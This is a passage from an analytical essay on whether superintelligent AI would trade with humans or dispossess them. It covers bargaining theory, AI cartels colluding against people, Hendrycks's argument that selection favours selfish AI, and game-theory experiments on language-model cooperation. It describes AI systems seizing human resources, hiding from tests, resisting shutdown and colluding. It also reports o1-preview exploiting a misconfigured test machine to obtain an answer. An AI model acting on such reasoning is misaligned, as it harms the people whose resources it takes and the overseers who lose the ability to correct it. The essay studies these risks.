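The arithmetic also assumes that the workers survive however little they earn. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived. But that work wasn't always worth the hay they ate, and owners sent them to the glue factory. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* starts from his example and separates what the principle means from what people read into it.

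Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that could collect all the Sun's light, sparing Earth's share would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, but Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People couldn't buy the sunlight either, unless they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it.

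Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in billings, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, and the more it could achieve with each chip, the more it could afford to pay them.

But they accept that an AI short of energy might do the work itself, because people need energy too. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a robot could do a worker's daily maintenance tasks using 2 kilowatt-hours, the AI would save energy by letting the worker starve, even before counting the energy used to grow food. Whether people stay employable depends partly on which resource runs short. A very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, as Salib and Goldstein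 suggest, but it might equally end a chip shortage and then run short of energy.

### Hume, ants and orangutans

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argues that justice exists only because it is useful to society. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, rules about property would have no use. He then imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thinks people should treat these creatures gently but would not owe them justice, and the creatures would own things only as long as people let them. *Hume on Resentment* explains that he denies such dealings would count as society, because society requires a degree of equality.

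This is hard to accept as a moral theory, since it seems to leave infants with no claim to justice, but it fits the seizure example well as a prediction about self-interested parties. The weak party there doesn't have to match the strong one, as long as it can reduce the strong party's payoff from seizure by more than 30.

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could do well over $5 worth of work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or clearing crumbs from a café floor. We can kill ants, but we can't force them to do this work. Grace argues that we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay for it. An AI could tell us these things, and even a creature with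 no skills could then offer to get out of the way, which would save the stronger party the trouble of killing it.

Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. But offering to get out of the way is a poor bargain. Ants that leave a house in exchange for a plate of honey do better than poisoned ants, but perhaps worse than ants left alone. If clearing people off some land would cost an AI 10, it would pay them at most 10 to leave, however much the land was worth to them. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while AI systems will probably be able to do everything we do eventually.

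Orangutans are a less comfortable comparison. They are intelligent and good at things that people are bad at, but they have no part in the human economy, and loggers and palm-oil growers clear the forests they live in. Voluntary exchange has made people rich but done nothing for orangutans, who can't own a forest or object to its sale.

People could at least speak up for themselves, but they would have to judge offers from something that understood them better than they understood themselves. They already agree to plenty of things they later regret. A superintelligence could offer a deal that both sides freely accepted but that left people worse off by their own standards.

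### Why a strong AI might hold back

The opposing case starts from the observation that powerful species rarely set out to destroy weaker ones. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People protect bees for their pollination, swim around jellyfish and ignore most plankton. By analogy, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also to avoid or use them, so ability alone doesn't determine what it would do.

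That last step is sound and is a fair answer to anyone who treats power as proof of hostility. But it doesn't show that the peaceful outcomes are likely, because destroying people could remain easier than avoiding them even if both became easier. A count of living species also leaves out those that people have already wiped out, often without meaning to. Our indifference endangers rainforest animals but not plankton, because we want the land the animals live on and rarely want the space plankton live in. A superintelligence with large projects might want most of what people depend on.

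An AI might also spare people in case they turn out to be useful later, since it couldn't undo their destruction. Suppose it would lose 10 units of value in total by sparing them, and it sees a one-in-five chance that they will prove to be worth 60. It would then gain 12 units on average, which is more than it would lose, so it spares them. But it may be able to keep what is useful about people without keeping the people themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that writers on AI safety have discussed a superintelligence that replaces human civilisation with a digital copy, which would preserve anything it might need from us while minimising the risk we posed and the resources we used.

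The risk of punishment by something stronger could also restrain the AI. In the example where the AI loses 10 by seizing, taking is worth 20 more to it than trading. A 2% chance that a more powerful AI or an alien civilisation would later punish it with a loss of 1,000 would cancel that gain. Treating the weak well would then be a kind of insurance. However, nobody knows whether such a power exists or what it would reward, and an AI that expected to meet a conqueror would have a reason to gather more resources first.

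### Rights as a reason for peace

AIs may have a reason to want a legal order if they fear one another. *Against Coercion* proposes that AIs should own the computing power they need to exist and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. It argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because the arrangement would protect AIs from each other as well as from people.

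Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs rights to trade over giving them a right not to be shut down. Rights to trade create something new for both sides, while a right not to be shut down helps AIs only by taking something from people. In the example where seizure costs 10, rights to trade would keep the peace if they more than doubled the strong party's gain from trade.

They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In 1999, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. All of this concerns people, who can usually hurt one another, so it is weak evidence about a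 party that could win at almost no loss. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, since these could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it.

People could give AIs a legal right to trade and still keep the power to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances people's rights against other interests through due process, and could do the same for AIs. Switching off an AI with rights would take more paperwork, but an AI that people could delete whenever they liked might resist, which the paper suggests would make shutdown more dangerous. The argument is about temporary shutdown, which an AI would have little reason to accept unless it believed that somebody would switch it on again. People would still need a way to make that promise credible.

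For now, people are the strong party. A company that owns an AI can keep everything the AI produces, while a company that trades with one has to pay for its work. Rights for AIs will last only if the people who could take those rights away expect to gain more from trading with AIs than from owning them.

### Sure shares and gambles

How much a strong party demands depends on what it wants resources for. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. War then brings each side 40% of the resources on average. An agent with linear values, for which each extra unit is worth as much as the last, would accept any sure share above 40%. Agents with other values would settle for less or hold out for more:

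| Value of holding a share *x* | Value of war | Smallest sure share worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 0.40 | 40% |
| √*x* (each unit is worth less than the last) | 0.45 | 20% |
| rises steadily to 1 at *x* = 10%, then stays there | 0.50 | 5% |
| *x*² (each unit is worth more than the last) | 0.32 | 57% |

Two agents like those in the bottom row could never agree on a division, because each would want more than half. They could still toss a coin for everything, which is worth 0.5 to each and destroys nothing.

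The agent with √*x* compromises only because it might lose. If it were certain to win, it would demand 80%, as the linear agent would. The agent that needs only a tenth would be content with a tenth however strong it became. People would therefore be much safer with a superintelligence whose wants can be fully satisfied than with one that values each extra unit a little less than the last.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI. He thinks that if one escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks training an AI to solve hard problems makes it relentless. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. It found a misconfigured control system on the testers' machine and used it to launch a new copy of the program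 with a command that revealed the answer.

This is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can be persistent about a task that has an end. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that an AI may end up with many goals, and that just one that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make it keep wanting more resources. Suppose an AI gets 1 point of value from securing a tenth of all resources, plus 0.1 times whatever share it holds. With even odds of winning, war is worth 0.54 to it and peace with a tenth is worth 1.01, so it keeps the peace. If it becomes certain to win, war is worth 1.08 and it attacks, even though peace already gave it nearly everything it wanted. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

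Even a slight preference for human survival could also save people. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than half a billionth of the AI's income, so an AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of that income would do it. Yudkowsky agrees that the outcome depends on what the AI wants, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make it want humans to survive.

### Outside the bargain

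Dawkins's petrol ring benefited its members at the drivers' expense. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the similar example of airlines, which compete for passengers but cooperate on frequent-flier schemes that lock customers in and let all the airlines raise their prices.

Suppose two sellers can make a product for $2 a unit, and customers buy 8 units at that price and one fewer for every dollar the price rises. At $2, the customers get $32 more in value than they pay, and the sellers make no profit. If the sellers agree to charge $6, they sell 4 units and make $16, and the customers' gain falls to $8. Of the $24 that the customers lose, $16 goes to the sellers and $8 goes to no one, because 4 fewer units are sold.

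The customers would do better to pay the sellers $17 to keep the price at $2, and by Coase's argument, they would if bargaining were free. But thousands of customers can't easily organise this. Paying would also encourage other sellers to threaten to form a cartel to get paid off.

AI pricing agents can already reach this kind of arrangement, and superintelligences could do it with much more than prices. Suppose two AIs and humanity each hold resources worth 10. Either AI could seize humanity's share alone, but it would lose 12 in the fight, so neither tries. Together they would lose only 6 in total, leaving 4 of humanity's 10 to split. Each AI ends up with 12 and humanity with nothing, and the total falls from 30 to 24. This is a win-win for the two AIs, but it is possible only because they can trust each other. The methods that help AIs cooperate, such as reading each other's code, could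 therefore make people less safe.

If people could join the bargaining and make binding offers, they could pay one of the AIs slightly more than 4 to refuse the plan. The other AI couldn't outbid them, because the plan yields only 4. People would then keep almost 6, which is what the seizure would have cost the AIs. If that cost fell to 1, people would have to pay 9 and would keep 1. Joining the negotiations would therefore protect people only as far as they could resist a seizure, much as Hume would have expected.

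To do better, people would need a right to their share that the AIs accepted before bargaining began. They would also need someone to enforce it other than the AIs that would gain by breaking it. AIs might uphold property rights for everyone because each feared being the next to lose its own. But they could instead agree to protect only parties that can inspect each other's code, which would leave people out. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often keep secure property without having a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their trade. People might live on similar terms in an economy run by AIs, as long as the AIs found them worth trading with.

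People would also have to know that a deal existed. AIs could agree on one in code, faster than anyone could read it, so requiring disclosure would help only if somebody could work out how the deal would affect outsiders. That would probably require other AIs, and people would need some assurance that those AIs had no stake in the deal.

Giving every affected person a veto would go too far the other way. Suppose an agreement makes its members better off by 10 in total and three outsiders worse off by 1 each. The members could compensate all three and still have 7 left. With a veto, each outsider could hold out for most of that 7, and the deal might collapse. Compulsory compensation avoids this, but then a court or other arbiter has to estimate each loss without knowing what the outsider would have accepted. People not yet born and animals can't accept or refuse anything, so somebody has to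 speak for them, and the parties to the deal have good reason to prefer a representative who asks for little.

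## Whether competition would still select among planning agents

In the bargains just described, people lose because a planner gains by taking what they have. They could also lose without any planner wanting them to, because competition can select among planners much as it does among organisms. The planners that grow fastest end up with most of the resources, regardless of what the others foresaw.

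Suppose AI systems run 100 firms of equal size. One firm reinvests all its income and doubles in size every year. The other 99 spend part of their income on things they value for their own sake, such as art or the comfort of people, and grow by 90% a year. After 90 years the first firm is as large as all the others combined, and after 180 years it holds 99% of the total. The replicator equation describes this process, which works the same way on planners as on bacteria, even though all 100 firms could calculate the result on the first day.

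A firm that foresees losing share to rivals that reinvest everything can keep its share by doing the same, but then it has nothing left to spend on its other goals. A patient firm could reinvest everything now and plan to spend once the competition ends. Until then it behaves exactly like a firm that wants only growth, so selection favours neither. Foresight can therefore protect a value that can wait, but it does less for one that requires spending now, such as concern for people alive today.

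### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems and that the result will be bad for people. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, none of which mentions genes:

- Variation: companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will be many AI systems with different goals and abilities.
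- Retention: developers build new systems out of old ones, so later systems resemble earlier ones.
- Differential success: people adopt and copy some systems more than others.

His next premise is that selection usually produces selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to earn more for its owner, and other firms will copy it. A system that is awkward to switch off will also stay in use longer.

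Hendrycks grants that selection sometimes favours cooperation, but he doesn't expect this to protect people, because reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer, and kinship and group selection would lead AIs to help one another. Selection could then produce win-win outcomes among AIs that exclude people.

He also thinks competition will be too strong for cautious developers to resist. In one of his examples, commanders at war can hand control of their weapons to AI. They believe this carries a 10% chance of losing control of the systems, but that they will certainly be defeated if only the enemy does it. Suppose the two sides are otherwise equally strong, and each values victory at 1 and either defeat or loss of control at 0.

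| Average payoff to a side that | if the enemy keeps human control | if the enemy uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| keeps human control | 0.50 | 0 |
| uses AI | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The 0.41 is the even chance of winning the war multiplied by the chance that neither side loses control (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides hand over control. A side does better by holding back, whatever the enemy does, only if it counts losing control as more than 4.5 units worse than defeat.

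### Wild or domesticated?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a broad sense of natural selection that includes breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for unguided selection.

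| Hendrycks's premise | Boudry and Friederich's answer |
|---|---|
| AI systems vary | accepted |
| Later systems resemble earlier ones | accepted, but developers also copy from rivals and redesign from scratch |
| Some systems spread more than others | accepted |
| Selection favours selfishness | true of blind selection only |
| Competition will make AIs selfish | not shown, as long as somebody guides the selection |

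On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems have met that test so far, because people decided which ones to build, copy and release. Whether domesticated systems are safe depends on what the people selecting them want. An army could select AI systems for killing, much as people have bred fighting dogs.

Part of the dispute is about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks counts an AI that puts somebody out of work as selfish, even if it has no aims. Boudry and Friederich point out that a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in a similar sense, because they spread by making dogs that people find cute. People have more to fear from an AI that tries to survive and dominate, and selection for usefulness need not produce one.

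Market competition doesn't always erode safety either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but this didn't make the selection blind.

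The airline example suggests that guided selection works when buyers hear about failures and know whom to blame, as passengers do after a crash. If an AI harms people other than its buyer, or does so years later, buyers have less reason to avoid it. Developers also have to detect the trait they want to remove. Suppose corner-cutting makes some variants of an AI 10% more profitable, so that users run 10% more copies of them, and that tests catch and remove a share *d* of these variants in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutting to honest variants then changes by a factor of 1.1(1 − *d*) per generation. Corner-cutting dies out if tests catch more than one in eleven of the variants that do it. If they catch only one in twenty, it spreads from 1% of the population to half in about 105 generations.

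Hendrycks worries that selfish systems would learn to hide from such tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to want to hide. They add that the deception would count as natural selection only if it built up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Rice farming gives a reason to expect it. For centuries, farmers weeding rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they recognised, and one form of the grass came to look like rice. This happened even though the grass had no desire to hide and the farmers kept weeding. Selection by people can therefore favour whatever they fail to notice.

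Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold if AI systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Someone could also set up such a contest deliberately, as researchers have done on a small scale with populations of language models. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own development to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when they could design their successors.

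This argument is convincing for a single superintelligence, or for several that act together, but less so for rivals. Even if each of the 100 firms could design its successors with perfect foresight, the one that spent everything on growth would still take over, because nobody would be guiding the competition between them. Hendrycks makes a similar point about human developers, who mostly select whatever keeps them competitive.

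### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result of such a contest an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little disappointed and contests that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections. By this definition, an evolutionary future need not be bad.

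Assadi's main historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering. If a valley could feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers would usually win a fight over the next valley. Over thousands of years, foragers died, moved away or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake because nobody chose it.

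Foresight alone would not have saved the foragers. A band that predicted the whole process would still have had to farm or lose its land, because no Stone Age band could make an agreement with every other. It is less clear that the result was unwanted, because nobody knows whether the foragers would have accepted the next ten thousand years as a whole.

Competition could also change what the competitors want. Digital minds might copy and modify themselves to work better, losing goals that didn't help, much as whales lost their legs. Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) explores futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being we care about. Assadi takes an extreme case from Bostrom's later work, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

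Modern life may make such futures look less likely than they are. Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suggests they can do this because they are rich and because technology changes too quickly for selection to finish. In the example of the 100 firms, the fastest grower holds less than 3% of the total after 20 years. If a new technology then favoured a different firm, it is possible that no firm would ever take over. But if invention slowed, selection would have time to finish.

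### Three ways to stop the race

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban or tax practices that help their users compete but that nobody wants to become universal. For example, a yearly levy of 5% on the resources of any firm that spent only on growth would cut that firm's growth from 100% to 90%, and it would stop gaining on the rest. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy of this kind that changes which forms of intelligent life multiply. It has to be global because firms could escape a local levy by moving.

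A world government might form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi observes that the largest units of organisation have grown over time, from cells to animals to states, but that no state has ever ruled the world. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% with the industrial revolution, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. But if the country's output grew relative to everyone else's by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach only about 76%. Even 95% might not be enough, because a small country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one. And a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

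Multilateral coordination removes competitive pressure by agreement, without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also worked together to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer. Future parties might place large deposits in escrow or build robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the machinery. In 2015 a contest invited programmers to write nuclear inspection software that looked trustworthy but gave false results. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as real warheads.

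Coordination becomes harder as the number of parties grows, especially if one defector can spoil the result. If each of 100 parties independently has a 99% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is only 37%. A fisher who cheats catches some extra fish, but a firm that breaks a limit on growth may soon be too large for the others to punish.

A strong defensive advantage makes agreement unnecessary, because a group can ignore its competitors and still survive. The sea protected foragers on the Andaman Islands in this way until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another. The patient firms described earlier could then safely spend what they had saved. But new weapons could end a defensive advantage, and a secure border doesn't prevent competition between the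 people inside it.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards fail, its probability is at least the product of the chance that there is no world government, the chance that coordination then fails, and the chance that defence fails after both. Assadi gives no estimates of these chances. If each were one half, the minimum would be 12.5%, before allowing for the possibility that people die out or lose power to AI first. If the three chances were equal, a person would have to be more than 78% confident in each safeguard for the minimum to be below 1%.

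### One chooser or many?

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. The reference page *Nick Bostrom* quotes a passage in which he says a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. A singleton could end selection between rivals at the top, but if it didn't care about the distant future, it could let its control weaken.

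*The Choice Transition* argues that for deliberate steering to overtake blind forces such as markets and arms races, somebody with enough power must understand new forces before they take hold, care about the long term and be able to coordinate. A coalition whose members have different aims could meet these conditions, and so could a well-informed democracy. The essay describes such a transition as very likely at some point and unlikely to be reversed.

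AI could bring the steering of competition closer by improving forecasts, negotiating on people's behalf, or concentrating power. But AI could also leave less room for choice. A company today can follow its owners' values and still make money, partly because its rivals are inefficient and employ people with consciences. AI firms might have neither limitation. One reader objects in a comment that steering would have to control every kind of competition forever, including competition between ideas inside the steering group. That standard is too strict, because the group would only have to stop the contests that could overthrow it, though it would have to recognise them in time.

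*WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter on AI from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, opposes the idea of an AI singleton. A government that expects a rival to build one could attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. The chapter also doubts that anyone could specify the right goals for a single ruler. It proposes extending the present system, in which many parties pursue their own ends through voluntary deals and keep one another in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, which sets institutions against one another to avoid tyranny, even though this makes government somewhat less efficient.

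The Foresight Institute acknowledges that this works only while each party is small compared with the rest of the world. A very large party may not need the protection that the rules give a small one. Hendrycks proposes a similar arrangement, in which a coalition of AIs restrains any member that tries to dominate. It would fail in the same way if one AI became stronger than all the others combined. Voluntary trade doesn't prevent one party from growing that large. The 100 firms never attack or cheat one another, yet after 90 years one of them is as large as the other 99 combined. Keeping many powers in existence therefore requires some limit on growth and someone to enforce it.

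### What control removes

A body strong enough to end the race would have no outside rivals to expose its mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson thinks civilisations may keep rising and falling unless they find ways to adapt other than through mass death and fragmentation. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government, lacking competition, would "rot" as old firms, legal systems and software seem to.

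If ten separate powers each have a 10% chance of adopting a policy that ruins them, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, and the survivors can learn from the failures. A world government with the same odds would have a 10% chance of ruining everyone. But if each power has a 1% chance of making a mistake that kills everyone, such as releasing an engineered plague, ten powers bring a 9.6% chance of extinction, compared with 1% for a world government. Whether many powers are safer than one therefore depends on whether a mistake harms only the power that makes it or everyone.

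Bad aims are harder to correct than mistakes, because a ruler who has them doesn't want to change them. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would have no outside society to show them that a better way of life was possible. AI could make such a state last longer. Leaders die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI could enforce the same values indefinitely, and its operators could reset it if its goals drifted.

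A world government could deliberately keep some competition, through elections, courts and regions that try different policies. Assadi's definition allows this because somebody would have chosen the contests. But rivals strong enough to remove a government that goes wrong might also be strong enough to restart the race that the government was meant to stop. If they were too weak to remove it, they could only ask it to change.

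## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers have put agents built on language models into the games that game theorists study, to see which outcomes they reach. Unlike the planners in a game-theory model, these agents might not behave as the model's author assumes. None of them is a superintelligence, but some reason much better than others. In the first large comparisons, the better reasoners cooperated less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if better planning led to more win-win outcomes.

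### Reasoning models that keep their points

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game. Four players each start with 100 points and either contribute them all to a common fund or keep them. The fund doubles, and the players share it equally. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes, so contributing leaves it 50 points worse off whatever the others do.

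Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models. Each model played a single round 100 times.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | the same, with extended thinking | 93% |

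GPT-4o also contributed less when Li and Shirado made it reason. When it wrote out 15 reasoning steps, it contributed 33% of the time, and asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Claude's small drop shows that reasoning doesn't always change a model's behaviour this much.

A self-interested planner that expects only one round should keep the points, so keeping them isn't necessarily short-sighted. The instructions gave the models no goal and described future interaction as "uncertain". By the formula for repeated games, contributing makes sense for a self-interested player only if there is more than a one-in-three chance of another round with partners who will stop contributing after any defection.

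The ten-round version is better evidence, because after each round the models were told they would play again with the same group. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players averaged 740. The o1 groups contributed only about 20% of the time throughout. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned.

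*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and contributions grew by 60% before the players shared them. The players also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and one whose members could not. Ordinary models contributed between 69% and 94% of their tokens, while reasoning models contributed between 27% and 63%. In the earlier experiment this one was based on, people contributed about 92%.

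Large contributions didn't guarantee a good result. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, contributed more than any other reasoning model. But its players earned only 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Each punishment takes 3 tokens from its target and 1 from the punisher, and this group punished almost as often as it rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each with this setting and with o1-preview, so those two results are less reliable than the others, which average five runs.

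### Six models under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested six newer models and told each to maximise its own points. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it also gets a bonus taken from the other. Every model played every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

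With no mechanism to support cooperation, the players captured 7% of the possible gain, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first, so reasoning before answering can't fully explain free-riding. The instruction to maximise points may account for part of the difference from the 2025 studies. Tewolde and colleagues also speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

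Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms. Under repetition, each pair had an 80% chance of playing another round, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with their payoffs. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. Finally, they simulated selection among the models. All six started with equal shares of a population, and for 1,000 steps the models that earned more than average gained share from the others.

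| Rules | Share of the possible gain, equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

These results make it harder to treat foresight and selection as alternatives, because the simulated selection was blind but acted on agents that could plan. It rewarded models only for what they currently earned. Selection removed the last cooperators when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it removed the models that still defected or couldn't use it. The same six planners and the same selection process ended up near universal defection or near universal cooperation, depending on the rules.

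Selection could not have produced those rules. The models wrote the contracts themselves, which takes some foresight, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for a player as defecting, whatever the others did. But the models didn't have to create a way to enforce the contracts, because the researchers' software carried out whatever the players agreed to.

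The simulation's setup also made it easier for cooperation to spread. Every model started with a sixth of the population, so cooperative ones didn't have to survive as rare mutants among defectors. No new models appeared later, so no model could evolve to exploit the winners. Some early success depended on weak partners. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest score when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest once selection had changed the population.

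Reputation worked much less well. The models met a new partner each round and could see the partner's record, but they captured only 32% of the possible gain. This share fell to 23% when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely. This looks like a failure of reasoning, because a good reputation is worth less then and a careful planner would cooperate less.

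Gains varied widely between models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what universal cooperation would have brought it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Each of the six models still did better on average than it had with no mechanism, so contracts were a win-win compared with the original games, but not compared with universal cooperation.

### Contracts in a busier market

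Contracts did badly in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. It could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to care only about its own total.

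Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen gradually added agents that always cheated. Across those rounds, the original agents gained 29% more with a mediator than with communication alone, but 7% less with contracts. With contracts, they were already gaining less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating agents joined.

The agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. A contract took several steps to propose, review and sign, and many agents saw the penalty for breaking it as a risk. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Delegating a trade to the mediator took one step and had no fee.

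Ng and Shen ran each version only once, with only one model, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. But the result gives a plausible reason why contracts could look better in a one-round game, where a single vote settled the contract for everybody, than in a market, where traders had to negotiate a new one for each deal. Superintelligences could probably draft and check contracts much faster than DeepSeek-V3, which would remove some of this disadvantage.

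Ng and Shen's market didn't collapse even without a mechanism. The agents dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly and could see how each had behaved, which gave them a reason to trade honestly. Selfish instructions therefore don't always lead to the near-universal defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in single rounds.

### Who trained the model

The largest comparison, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded more than 800,000 decisions. The models scored similarly on coordination, competition and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

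Affonso found that who developed a model was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned. Extended reasoning made little difference in the two models that the study tested both with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it.

Newer models also did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57%. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so even within one company the trend depends on the models compared.

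The most capable models in the study played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, usually facing each strategy once per game, while the smaller models also played one another. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may come from this difference in opponents. But Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano only 2%, so the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap.

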